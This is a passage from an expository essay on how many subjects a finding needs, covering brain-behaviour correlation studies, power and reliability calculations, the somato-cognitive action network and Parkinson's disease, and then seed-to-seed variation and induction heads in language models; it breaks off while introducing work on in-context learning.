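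A study linking brain scans to behaviour tests a claim about differences between people, so no single case can establish it. One person gives only one point on the graph, and two people nearly always give a perfect correlation, because a straight line fits any two points. Caramazza could generalise from one patient because he assumed that healthy people share the same cognitive system, but here researchers want to explain the differences between healthy people.

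### Correlations in three large datasets

Brain scanning costs about $1,000 an hour, and the typical imaging study has had about 25 participants. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three much larger datasets to test whether 25 people are enough to link brain scans to behaviour.

| Dataset | People | Age in years | Resting scan per person |
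|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) | 11,874 | 9–10 | 20 minutes |
| Human Connectome Project (HCP) | 1,200 | 22–35 | 60 minutes |
| UK Biobank | 35,735 | 40–69 | 6 minutes |

The main analysis used 3,928 ABCD children who had kept still enough in the scanner. The researchers correlated brain measures with 41 traits and other characteristics, which gave about 11 million correlations. The median, ignoring sign, was 0.01, about what a sample of this size would produce if every true correlation were zero. Only 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest that replicated in a second sample was 0.16, so the brain feature accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the trait. Adjusting for family income, ethnicity and similar factors shrank the strongest correlations a little. The three datasets gave similar results when cut to the same size, despite differences in age and scanner.

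Marek and colleagues then drew random samples of different sizes from the children to see what smaller studies would have found. With 25 children per sample, the range containing 99% of the results extended 0.52 either side of the true correlation. Two teams could therefore study the same brain feature and trait and report strong correlations in opposite directions.

### How many people a small correlation needs

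A standard calculation gives the number of people a study needs. Applying the function atanh to a correlation r puts it on a scale where its standard error is about 1/√(n − 3) for n people. To pass the usual 5% threshold, an estimate must lie 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass it 80% of the time, the true value must lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.8 in all. Solving for n gives

n ≈ (2.8 / atanh r)² + 3

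| True correlation | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 190 |
| 0.16 | 300 |
| 0.10 | 780 |
| 0.06 | 2,200 |

The number of people needed rises with the square of the precision required, so detecting a correlation half as large takes roughly four times as many people. This also limits what a negative result can show. *From big associations to big practices* describes a study of 1,107 people that found no significant relationship between the main personality traits and brain structure. By the formula, a sample of that size has 80% power only for correlations above about 0.08, so the study could easily have missed smaller ones.

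These figures are for a single test. The ABCD analysis included 77,421 connections between pairs of regions, so it needed a stricter significance threshold, as lesion maps do. Marek and colleagues used one in ten million. That raises the 2.8 in the formula to about 6.2, so detecting a correlation of 0.06 would take about 10,500 people. Their own estimate was 9,500.

They also split the children into two halves of 1,964 and checked whether a correlation was significant, with the same sign, in both. At the 5% significance threshold, this happened only 25% of the time, and with fewer than 500 children per sample, about 5% of the time. The rates are low partly because the effect has to be detected in both samples. If the chance of detecting it is 50% in each, it will be detected in both only a quarter of the time.

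### Why significant results from small studies are too large

A small study can reach significance only if its estimate is large. The table shows what this means when the true correlation is 0.06.

| People | Smallest correlation that reaches significance | Chance of a significant result | Minimum exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 6% | 6.6 times |
| 100 | 0.20 | 9% | 3.3 times |
| 500 | 0.09 | 27% | 1.5 times |
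| 2,200 | 0.04 | 80% | None |

When a team with 25 participants gets a significant result, the estimated correlation is at least 6.6 times too large, and about one time in five it has the wrong sign. This can happen without any dishonesty. If journals prefer significant results, most published studies will be ones whose estimates chance has inflated, and researchers who use those correlations to plan new studies will again recruit too few people.

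A stricter significance threshold reduces false positives but makes overestimation worse, because only correlations that are even more inflated can pass it. Marek and colleagues found that even with 1,000 people, half of the significant correlations were at least twice their true size.

### What better measurement buys

Several replies proposed measuring each person better instead of recruiting more people. Noise in either measurement hides part of a real relationship. The reliability of a measure is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same people, and the attenuation formula shows its effect:

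observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of brain measure × reliability of trait measure)

Marek and colleagues reported a reliability of 0.90 for the ABCD cognitive test. The reliability of functional connectivity varied with the dataset and was highest in the one with the longest scans. If the true correlation is 0.10 and the trait measure always has a reliability of 0.90, the formulas give these results:

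| Connectivity measured as in | Reliability of connectivity | Observed correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 0.39 | 0.059 | 2,200 |
| ABCD | 0.48 | 0.066 | 1,800 |
| HCP | 0.79 | 0.084 | 1,100 |
| Both measures perfect | 1.00 | 0.100 | 780 |

Using the most reliable scans instead of the least reliable halves the number of people a study needs. But even with perfect measurement, a study would still need 780 people, because better reliability cannot raise a correlation above its true value. Measurements of cortical thickness already have a reliability above 0.96, and their correlations with behaviour are no larger than those of less reliable measures.

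Measuring behaviour reliably matters as much as the scan. Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) found in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* that a smaller sample with highly reliable behavioural data could match or sometimes beat a large one with moderately reliable data. Going from hundreds of participants to thousands brought the full benefit only when the behavioural data were highly reliable.

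Rosenberg and Finn (2022), in *How to establish robust brain–behavior relationships without thousands of individuals*, point out that many classic laboratory tasks measure differences between people poorly because people vary so little on them. This lack of variation makes the Stroop task suitable for a small group study, since nearly everyone shows the effect.

They also recommend scanning people while they do something relevant to the trait. Cardiologists similarly look for abnormal heart rhythms while the patient exercises on a treadmill rather than at rest. The evidence for scanning during tasks is mixed. *Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior* (2026) reports coherent associations, in about 500 people, between behaviour and brain activity during tasks. However, when Marek and colleagues correlated 86 measures of task activity with 39 measures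 of behaviour, the correlations were about as small as those from resting scans.

Researchers can also increase the correlation by choosing participants who differ more. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that such design choices can make findings easier to replicate. According to VUMC News (2024), they analysed more than 77,000 scans from 63 studies. Suppose a trait and a brain feature correlate at 0.10 in the population, and a team recruits enough people with very high and very low scores to double the trait's standard deviation. If the relationship is linear, the correlation in the sample rises to about 0.20, and the team needs 200 people instead of 780. The larger correlation describes the sample, so quoting it for the general population would overstate the relationship.

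### Predicting a trait from the whole brain

Marek's smallest correlations came from testing one brain feature at a time. A multivariate model combines thousands of features into a single prediction, so it can add up many weak signals. For crystallised intelligence (roughly, vocabulary and acquired knowledge), the best model's predictions correlated at 0.39 with the actual scores of children it had not been trained on, compared with 0.16 for the best single connection.

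Such models easily overfit, which means they learn chance patterns in the sample along with the real one. The correlation between predicted and true scores averaged 0.46 in the children used for training and 0.17 in new children.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that researchers should never use the first figure as an estimate. The standard practice is cross-validation, which means repeatedly training the model on part of the sample and testing it on the rest. When Spisak and colleagues did this with the HCP data, the estimates were no longer too high on average. They also used a different prediction method, and samples of 75 to 500 people were enough for five of the six characteristics they tried. The five were age, which they included for reference, and four cognitive characteristics.

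In a 2023 reply to that paper, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues ran the same code on the ABCD data. With 1,000 children for training, 31% of 64 analyses replicated, compared with 14% with 500 children and none with 75. This was a harder test in some ways, because half the analyses used cortical thickness, which predicts behaviour less well. Counting only the analyses of functional connectivity, 44% replicated with 1,000 children. The ABCD children also had shorter scans and were scanned at 21 sites instead of one, so the comparison does not show why the results were worse.

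Much of the disagreement is about which traits researchers should plan for. Both teams found that the best-predicted trait, general cognitive ability, replicates with a few hundred people, and neither claims that most traits do. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* found much the same with scans of the brain's wiring, where 21 of 58 traits and other measures replicated with at most 425 people in the first sample. The scans explained less than 2% of the variation in the traits and measures that needed more than 400 people. That is too little to be of much practical use, such as in a medical test, but a scientist may still want to know whether a weak relationship exists.

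A model can also be fairly accurate on average and still be unreliable for a given person. *From maps to models*, a survey published in January 2026, trained models on different samples and compared their predictions for the same individuals. Using UK Biobank data, it found that agreement between the models passed 0.5 (where 1 is perfect) only with training samples of at least 10,000 people, and then for only 17 of 74 measures.

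### Looking for larger effects within people

Gratton, Nelson and Gordon (2022) suggested in *Brain-behavior correlations* that researchers could either collect very large samples to detect small effects or design focused studies with larger effects. Focused studies often compare a person with themselves under different conditions, so that stable differences between people cancel out.

This approach has worked well with few participants. Rosenberg and Finn describe three influential studies that together scanned 19 people. One found a patch of cortex that responds to faces in 12 of 15 participants, and later researchers have found it in nearly everyone they tested. Another showed that a patient who seemed to be in a vegetative state could change her brain activity at will. The third tracked changes in brain organisation in three volunteers who each had an arm in a cast. Marek and colleagues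 agree that small studies of this kind are sound and excluded them from their criticism, although some press coverage treated the paper as if it applied to all brain imaging.

But these studies answer a different question, because a relationship between people can be the reverse of the relationship within each person. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, yet any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, a network that strengthens whenever someone concentrates may not be stronger in people who concentrate well, and only comparing many people can show whether it is.

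Rosenberg and Finn propose combining comparisons between people with evidence of changes within one person. In their example, researchers built a model that uses functional connectivity to predict how well different people sustain attention, and tested it on separate datasets. They found that its predictions also rose and fell with a single person's attention over minutes, days and months, and changed when people took drugs that affect attention. A correlation between people could come from a third factor, such as education. The correlation is harder to explain that way if the same brain measure also changes with one person's attention.

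### Longer scans or more participants

A team with a fixed budget still has to choose between scanning more people and scanning each for longer. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, worked out how the accuracy of multivariate predictions depends on the number of people, N, and the minutes of scanning for each, T. One source of error shrinks in proportion to 1/N and another in proportion to 1/(N × T), much as in the formula for the variance of a group mean. When scans are short, the second source is larger, so doubling the scan time helps almost as much as doubling the sample. Once scans are long enough to measure each person's connectivity well, extra minutes add little, and further improvement comes mainly from adding people.

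In the HCP data, adding people improved predictions more than scanning each person for longer. With 200 people scanned for 14 minutes each, predictions of a general cognitive score correlated at 0.33 with the true scores. Increasing the sample to 700 raised the correlation to 0.45. Scanning the original 200 people for 58 minutes each raised it only to 0.40, even though this took more scanning in total.

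The best scan length depends on how much it costs to recruit and test each participant before the scan begins. Suppose this overhead is $500 a person, scanning costs $500 an hour and the budget is $1 million. The team could scan about 1,710 people for 10 minutes or 1,330 people for 30 minutes. The second plan loses 22% of the participants but more than doubles the total scanning time. Ooi and colleagues put the best scan length in this case at 34.5 minutes, which allows about 1,270 people. If each participant also needs a PET scan that raises the overhead to $5,000, the best length is 159 minutes, which allows about 160 people.

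Across nine datasets, 30-minute scans were the cheapest on average for reaching a given accuracy, saving 22% compared with 10-minute scans. Scanning for too long wasted less money than stopping too early. These figures come from 76 traits and other characteristics that the model fitted well. Most of those it fitted badly were ones that brain scans hardly predicted, so the calculation offers little guidance for them.

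Behler and Breakspear (2026), in *From associations and predictions to perturbations and mechanisms*, accept the calculation but warn that smaller samples may include even fewer people from minorities already underrepresented in brain imaging, and that a model can fail on groups it was not trained on. They add that older people may find it painful to lie still for half an hour. Their more basic objection is that accurate prediction does not explain how the brain works. A brain feature associated with poor memory might cause it, result from it or help the person compensate for it. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what happens when something changes the brain, such as a lesion, a drug or electrical stimulation. Patients such as H.M. supplied that kind of evidence, which researchers do not get by adding participants to a correlational study.

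### More data on a badly defined category

Five years before Marek's paper, Medina and Fischer-Baum (2017), in *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data*, questioned whether larger datasets would solve the field's problems. They mainly criticised software that pools published imaging studies. One such system, Neurosynth, searches the text of more than 11,000 papers and maps the brain regions associated with a word such as "language".

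Medina and Fischer-Baum object that language is not one mental process. Speaking and understanding can break down separately, as can reading and listening, so a map of "language" mixes several processes. Pooling studies removes errors that differ at random between them, but if most studies of one process also engage a second, the average will still include the second. They doubt that 500 studies of such a category would teach us much more than 25, and argue that "big data" needs "big theory" to succeed.

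The same objection applies to the traits in brain-wide association studies. Suppose a questionnaire score is the sum of two unrelated problems that vary equally, and a brain feature correlates at 0.14 with the first and not at all with the second. Its correlation with the total is 0.10, so a study needs twice as many people to detect it, and the result won't show which problem the feature is related to. If the feature correlates at 0.14 with one problem and −0.14 with the other, its correlation with the total is zero, and even a study of a million people that used only the total would miss both relationships.

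A highly reliable score can still combine different things. The ABCD measure of children's mental health, for example, is a total over many kinds of problem. Its reliability is 0.94, higher than that of the cognitive test, yet brain scans predict it less well. This may be because the category is badly defined, or because the true relationship is weaker. *The motion sensitivity and predictive utility of different estimates*, published in March 2026, argues that summed scores often capture the intended trait poorly, and that better brain measures cannot increase the correlations much until measures of behaviour improve too.

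Medina and Fischer-Baum give orthography, the knowledge of how words are spelled, as an example of a category that needed dividing. Researchers found that it consists of several processes, even though it sounds specific enough to be one. They did this by studying individual stroke patients who had lost some of these processes and kept others.

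## A motor network found in a few people and checked in thousands

Close study of individuals also led researchers to revise one of the best-known maps in neuroscience. The primary motor cortex is a strip of tissue that runs from the top of the brain down each side and sends commands to the muscles. Textbooks show it as a continuous map of the body, with the feet at the top, the hands in the middle and the face at the bottom. In 2023 Evan Gordon, Nico Dosenbach and colleagues reported that regions with a different function interrupt this map. They found these regions in seven people and then looked for them in data averaged over thousands. This appears to fit the common view that researchers form hypotheses from individual cases and test them in large groups.

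### Penfield's map

Starting in the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied a weak current to the motor cortex of patients during surgery and noted which part of the body moved. Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues recount in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex* (2023) that about half the sites produced a movement, usually of the foot, hand or mouth. Penfield combined the results from many patients in a drawing of a distorted little man, the homunculus, lying along the motor cortex. He later called it "a cartoon of representation in which scientific accuracy is impossible."

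The textbook map was therefore a kind of group average, and it left out observations that did not fit. Surgeons historically did not record the sites where stimulation produced no movement. Stimulation almost never moved the torso or shoulder alone. Some patients felt an urge to move while knowing they were holding still, and others moved and denied it. Experiments on monkeys also conflicted with a continuous map. In some, the areas for the wrist, elbow and shoulder lay in rings around the area for the fingers. In others, longer stimulation produced whole actions, such as feeding or taking a defensive posture.

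### Dense sampling and the blur in averaged maps

A resting scan of 6 to 20 minutes gives a noisy estimate of functional connectivity, so researchers usually average over many people. Dense sampling instead reduces the noise by scanning the same person for hours. If the noise is independent from one minute to the next, 356 minutes of scanning give an estimate nearly eight times as precise as 6 minutes do, which is enough to map one person's brain without using data from others.

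Averaging over people works well only if the same function lies in the same place in everyone. Software can line up the folds of different brains, but Becker notes that the folds do not show where one person's functional areas begin and end. Suppose a region is 8 millimetres wide, and its centre varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 millimetres. At the region's average position, only 38% of people have it, and 8 millimetres further along the strip, 24% do. The averaged map therefore shows a faint, blurred region, although each person's region has sharp edges. Adding more people measures the 38% more precisely but does not reduce the blur. A region 40 millimetres wide would look almost the same after averaging, because 99% of people would have it at its average position.

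Dosenbach was one of the ten volunteers in an early project of this kind, the Midnight Scan Club. *Precision dynamical mapping using topological data analysis reveals a hub-like transition state* describes how each volunteer came in for twelve sessions that began at midnight and spent five hours in total resting in the scanner. According to *Learning Cortical Parcellations Using Graph Neural Networks*, the project aimed to map each person's connections in detail and see how much people differ. By 2017 the researchers had separated the foot, hand and mouth areas in individual brains, but they did not recognise anything unusual between them. For the later study, Gordon and colleagues used voxels 2.4 millimetres across instead of 4, each about a fifth of the volume.

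### What appeared in seven adults

Three of the seven adults came from Washington University in St. Louis and four from Cornell. Each supplied between 172 and 1,813 minutes of resting scans, or roughly 3 to 30 hours. Gordon and colleagues chose a line of points down the left motor strip and, for each point, mapped the parts of the brain whose activity rose and fell with it. They expected each point to connect mainly to the matching point on the other side of the brain and to the neighbouring cortex that handles touch. Three areas fitted this pattern, the same ones that became active when the person moved a foot, a hand or the tongue.

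Three other areas did not fit. One lay between the foot and hand areas, one between the hand and mouth areas, and one below the mouth area. They were strongly connected to one another on both sides of the brain, and to the cingulo-opercular network, a set of regions that helps plan and control actions. Gordon and colleagues called them inter-effector regions because they alternate with the areas for the effectors, the body parts that carry out a movement. They named the wider system the somato-cognitive action network, or SCAN.

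People inspecting maps by eye can see patterns that aren't there, so the researchers also ran a program that divides the brain into networks from the data alone. It identified the same regions in all seven people, and the pattern reappeared in separate scans of the same individuals. In all seven, the inter-effector regions had thinner cortex than the foot, hand and mouth areas and stronger connections to the cingulo-opercular network.

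To find out what the regions do, the team ran much longer experiments on two of the seven people. Each spent 244 minutes in the scanner making 25 different movements, and another 132 minutes on a task that separated planning a movement from carrying it out. Moving a hand or foot activated only the area for that body part, while tensing the abdomen or raising an eyebrow activated several inter-effector regions at once. Unlike the foot, hand and mouth areas, the inter-effector regions were also more active during planning than during movement. To check whether the inter-effector regions simply control the voice, Gordon and colleagues had three people repeat an "ee" sound. The activity stayed within the mouth area.

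Data from the same two people provided a direct test of Penfield's map. Bending the elbow should produce a single peak of activity if the strip is one continuous map, but two peaks, one above the finger area and one below, if the arm areas lie in rings around the fingers. Two peaks fitted the data better than one for every movement in both people, except for hand movements in one of them. This exception is consistent with the rings, because the hand lies at their centre, where there should be a single peak.

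### What each wider check tested

Gordon and colleagues then looked for the pattern in other people, at other ages and in another species. The checks tested different things.

| Evidence | Individuals | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages from four datasets | About 8,900 people | Presence outside the original seven | Present |
| Dense sampling of children | A newborn, an 11-month-old and a 9-year-old | Development | Not visible, detectable and almost adult-like, respectively |
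| Dense sampling after strokes around birth | One 13-year-old boy | Survival after early damage | Present |
| Scans of macaque monkeys | Nine animals | Presence in another species | Two possible counterparts |
| Earlier records of brain stimulation | Surgical patients | Function | No movement from the middle region |

The paper gives the total for the large datasets as about 50,000 people, roughly the number who took part in the three biggest studies. The averages came from far fewer people, including the same 3,928 children whom Marek and colleagues had used to study small correlations between brains and behaviour. Scott Marek was an author of both papers.

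In the averages, the pattern was clear only "once recognized", and the researchers had to discard more of the weaker connections than in an individual's map before it stood out. The pattern was therefore already in the averaged data, and someone might eventually have noticed it there. According to Scientific American's *Scientists discover brain network that may cause Parkinson’s disease*, neuroscientist Hesheng Liu's team in Beijing had also seen strange patterns in the motor cortex.

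But an averaged map could not have shown what the pattern meant. If a spot in the averaged map has moderate connections to both the hand area and the cingulo-opercular network, everyone might have a region there that is connected to both, or half the people might have part of the hand area there and the other half an inter-effector region. Only maps of individuals can show which is true. The usual motor task would not have helped much either, because it includes only movements of the foot, hand and tongue, and in the two people tested at length, moving the hand or foot did not activate the new regions.

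The evidence on development is thin because it comes from a different child at each age. The newborn may have lacked the pattern because of its age, or because that baby was unusual or harder to scan. For nine-year-olds, the average over thousands of children of about the same age makes up for relying on a single child.

The boy with strokes had lost the top third of his motor cortex, yet he played competitive baseball. His surviving hand area was small and lower down than usual, with inter-effector regions above and below it. Gordon and colleagues take the survival of this pattern as a sign that the network matters for normal movement. This one case shows that the pattern can survive severe early damage, but not that the network was the reason he moved so well.

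The closest thing to a failed replication comes from monkeys. *Somatotopic functional connectivity gradients in the monkey and human striatum* reports that the pattern was not clear in the average across macaques, although some individual animals showed hints of it. Monkeys may lack the full network, or averaging may have blurred it, as it does in people. Densely sampling several more monkeys would help decide between these explanations.

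### Whether seven people were enough

Each of the seven adults was a new test of the prediction that three regions with particular connections would lie between and below the known areas. One brain might have been an anomaly, like the hearts that misled Botallo, but seven in a row were very unlikely to share the same anomaly. The seven cases had therefore established that a human motor cortex can have this layout and that Penfield's continuous map is not true of everyone.

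The results from the seven volunteers could not establish how common the layout is. Even if they had been a random sample, seven positive cases out of seven would be consistent with up to 35% of the population lacking it. They were also all healthy adults under 40, and six were men. The averages included thousands of women, children and older people, so the pattern is very unlikely to be peculiar to the original volunteers. But the averages do not establish its prevalence either, because a pattern can appear in an average even if a minority of people lack it.

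Researchers could estimate how common the regions are by checking for them in a large collection of individual brain maps. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* describes a collection with maps from more than 9,900 people, though short scans would miss the regions in some of them.

Evidence from other methods helps to rule out errors that affect every scan in the same way. Gordon and colleagues remapped the stimulation sites from a large surgical study and found an area where the current had never produced movement in anyone. It matched the middle inter-effector region. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the current may have been too weak to work there. Recordings from electrodes inside the brain are more convincing. They showed that a spot between the foot and hand areas was active during movements of the foot, hand and mouth.

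The network's function was much less certain than its existence, because the main experiments on planning involved only two people. In the preprint *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network*, Sadiq and Waugh (2026) tested the network's role in planning in a group of healthy adults. The network was 3.4 times as active when a cue announced the movement as during the movement. This supports a role in preparation, though part of the response to the cue may come from paying attention to it.

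Studies of patients also fit this picture, but less directly. *The role of the left primary motor cortex in apraxia* examined people who had trouble imitating meaningless finger gestures after a stroke, even with the unaffected hand. This difficulty was associated with damage to a part of the motor cortex that overlaps the middle inter-effector region. The researchers did not map the network in these patients, so damage to something else in the same area could explain the result.

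### The salience network in depression

In 2024 Charles Lynch and colleagues used dense sampling to study people with depression, scanning some of them up to 62 times over a year and a half. Their main finding was that the salience network, a set of regions that respond to important events, took up more of the brain in people with depression (summarised in Dukart, Lotter and Eickhoff, 2024, *Moving towards precision psychiatry*).

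Most earlier studies could not have detected this. As Buehler, Zhang and Roiser explain in *A commentary on frontostriatal salience network expansion in individuals in depression* (2025), researchers usually draw the borders of brain networks from a group average and apply them to everyone. With the same borders for everyone, no one's network can appear larger than anyone else's. A person with an enlarged network will instead seem to have unusual connectivity in the regions next to it.

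Repeated scans of a few people showed that the network's size stayed stable over time, but a comparison between groups was needed to show that an enlarged network is associated with depression. Lynch and colleagues also found the enlargement in some children before they developed depression. This makes it unlikely that the illness caused the enlargement, but a third factor, such as a genetic difference, could cause both.

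### Claims about Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease kills cells deep in the brain that produce the chemical dopamine. It causes tremor and slow movement, but also affects sleep, digestion, mood and thinking. A patient who can barely walk may suddenly run in an emergency. A fault in a network that links planning, movement and the internal organs might explain these symptoms more easily than damage to areas that each control one body part.

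Liu's team tested this idea with Dosenbach and Gordon in *Parkinson’s disease as a somato-cognitive action network disorder* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026). The study used data on 863 people, of whom 136 were healthy and 117 had other movement disorders. The deep brain structures involved in Parkinson's disease had stronger connections to SCAN than to the foot, hand and mouth areas. The connections to SCAN were also stronger in 65 patients with Parkinson's than in 60 healthy people of similar age, and the difference appeared again in a second, smaller sample. The researchers did not find stronger connections in people with essential tremor, dystonia or ALS, which also affect movement.

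The difference between the groups is moderate, about 0.6 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would have stronger connections than a randomly chosen healthy person only about two times in three. The relationship with symptoms is weaker, with no correlation stronger than 0.19. Patients with stronger connections had slightly worse motor symptoms but did slightly better on a test of cognition and had less anxiety and depression. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that the same excess connectivity produces both the physical and the mental symptoms.

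The treatment data are more persuasive, because they involve changing the brain. Connectivity between SCAN and the deep structures fell after patients took the drug levodopa, and it was lower with an implanted brain stimulator on than off. But successful treatment changes many things at once, and moving more easily may itself change a patient's connectivity.

A randomised trial with 36 patients comes closest to testing cause and effect. For two weeks, half received magnetic stimulation aimed at their own SCAN regions and half received it over the ordinary motor areas. Neither the patients nor their assessors knew who was in which group. Scores on a standard scale of motor symptoms fell by 13.5 points in the SCAN group and 6.5 in the other, hence the claim that targeting the network doubled the benefit. Nobody received sham stimulation, so the trial does not show how much of either improvement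 came from the stimulation itself. Among ten other patients, who were treated with ultrasound, Practical Neurology reports a correlation of 0.68 between improvement and how close the treated spot was to the SCAN target. With so few patients, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

Dosenbach said in WashU Medicine's *Brain network responsible for Parkinson’s disease identified* (2026) that the work "demonstrates that Parkinson's is a SCAN disorder". Peter Strick, a neurobiologist who did not take part, was more measured, telling KIOS in *This complex brain network may explain many of Parkinson's stranger symptoms* (2026) that the finding fits growing evidence that the disease affects whole networks.

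In Science Media Centre Spain's *Researchers study the role of a new brain network in Parkinson's disease* (2026), the neurophysiologist Guglielmo Foffani objected that correlations between resting scans do not show actual changes in the brain's connections. He also thought that the stimulation trial was small and had possible technical confounds, and that the evidence did not yet justify the paper's title. José Morales-García, who studies Parkinson's disease, pointed out that the research had concentrated on movement and left the other symptoms largely unexplored.

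Later work has not settled these points. In *The somato-cognitive action network in parkinsonian gait dysfunction and closed-loop neuromodulation*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) accept that the choice of target affected overall motor scores, but note that the trial could not show whether stimulation helps patients who freeze while walking, because it combined walking with other abilities in a single score. In a preprint, *Frontal stimulation reshapes SCAN connectivity and improves motor function in Parkinson’s disease* (2026), Panda, Brissenden and colleagues report that stimulating the prefrontal cortex, outside the motor strip, also improved movement and changed the network's connectivity. Doctors might therefore be able to influence the network without aiming at it directly. According to WashU Medicine, Dosenbach is planning further trials for walking problems together with Turing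 Medical, a company he co-founded. Because of that financial interest, a larger trial by an independent team would be more convincing.

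## Attention heads followed across many language models

Neuroscientists have to recruit more people to learn whether a finding in one brain holds for others. Researchers who study neural networks can train more of them, changing only the random seed, to see how much a finding depends on the particular network.

### Why a trained network counts as an individual

Networks trained from different seeds end up with different weights, but they may still behave alike. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, using BERT, one of the leading language models at the time. They started from the same copy of BERT in 100 separate runs and trained it further to decide whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier added on top of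 BERT.

On the standard test, the 100 instances were nearly indistinguishable, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two instances gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. McCoy and colleagues then used a harder test, designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swapped sentences like these, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who tested only one instance could have concluded that BERT ignores word order completely, or that it takes word order partly into account.

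In five of the six main categories of the harder test, however, the instances' scores were fairly consistent. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better instances as using grammar and the worse ones as treating a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. It also cites a later finding that the two groups occupy separate regions in the space of possible weights, with poorly performing weights between them.

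Some of the variation between runs is luck, because one instance may happen to suit the particular questions in a test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimated how much by training a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller version and 2.24 for the larger. With an unlimited supply of questions, the standard deviations would have been about 0.21 and 2.08. Real differences between runs therefore accounted for only about 7% of the variance in the smaller version's scores, but about 86% in the larger version's. A range from 0% to 66% is far too wide to come from this kind of luck.

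Networks that perform equally well can also differ internally. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten instances of an image-classification network, changing only the random seed. Their accuracies were all between 84.4% and 85.9%. The researchers showed each instance the same 1,000 images and measured how differently it responded to each pair of images at every layer (stage of processing). The patterns of these differences were very similar across instances in the first layer, but by the last layer, the patterns of two instances shared only 44% of their variance on average. Changing the seed made about as much difference as training on entirely different pictures of the same kinds of object.

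The instances still placed the ten categories in much the same relation to one another, but arranged the individual images within them differently. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to each category and compared only those averages, the shared variance in the last layer rose to 88%. The figures depend on the distance measure, and another common one gave 95% for the categories and 74% for the images. Mehrer and colleagues concluded that neuroscientists who use such networks as models of the brain may need to study groups of instances. Changing the architecture adds further variation. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports that vision networks of different designs did not converge on a single solution, even when trained on the same images.

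### What an attention head does

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Most current models are transformers, which represent each token in the text as a list of numbers. Every layer adds to these numbers. An attention head carries information from one token to another, and each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a head's contribution in a form that amounts to

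amount added at token i = sum over tokens j up to i of (attention from i to j) × M × (numbers at token j)

The attention values depend on the text. They are positive and add up to 1, so they determine how much each token contributes. M is a table of weights that stays fixed after training and determines what information the head copies. Where a head takes information from and what it does with that information are therefore separate questions.

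A circuit can consist of several heads in different layers, with later heads using the output of earlier ones. To find out what a head contributes, researchers ablate it, which means running the model with the head's output set to zero or replaced by its average over many texts, so that the output no longer carries information about the current text. As in a single-subject experiment, they can then undo the change and try another in the same instance of the model.

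Ablation results can still be misleading. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that later parts of a model may partly compensate for a missing head, so a small effect does not prove that the head was unimportant. A large effect can also mislead. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once because it upsets other regions further along the pathway, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover.

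### How an induction head continues a repeated sequence

The best-known circuit in language models continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a model has read the tokens "pen lamp frog pen" and has to predict the next one. "Lamp" is a good guess, because it followed "pen" the first time.

The circuit needs two heads. The earlier one is a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity to the later token's position.

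| Position | Token | Information added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pen | None |
| 2 | lamp | Comes after "pen" |
| 3 | frog | Comes after "lamp" |
| 4 | pen | Comes after "frog" |

The other head, the induction head, is in a later layer. It compares the current token, "pen" at position 4, with the information in the right-hand column. Position 2 matches, so it receives most of the attention. The head then copies the token there, which makes the model more likely to predict "lamp". If the text continues with "lamp", the same steps make "frog" the likely next token.

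The procedure works for any tokens, including random ones the model has never seen together, so it does not depend on memorised phrases. Researchers therefore test for it by giving the model a random sequence twice and measuring how strongly each head attends, during the second copy, to the token that followed the current one in the first copy.

An induction head can't work this way in a model with a single attention layer, because it needs information that an earlier head has already added. Elhage and colleagues studied very small models without MLP layers, the parts of an ordinary transformer that process each token separately, and found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. In one two-layer model, they worked out how an induction head operates from the weights alone, without running the model. This kind of single-case study is impossible with a human brain,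 because researchers can't read all of its connections.

### From small models to large ones

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* whether the same circuit explains in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. They measured how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They followed 34 models through training, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights).

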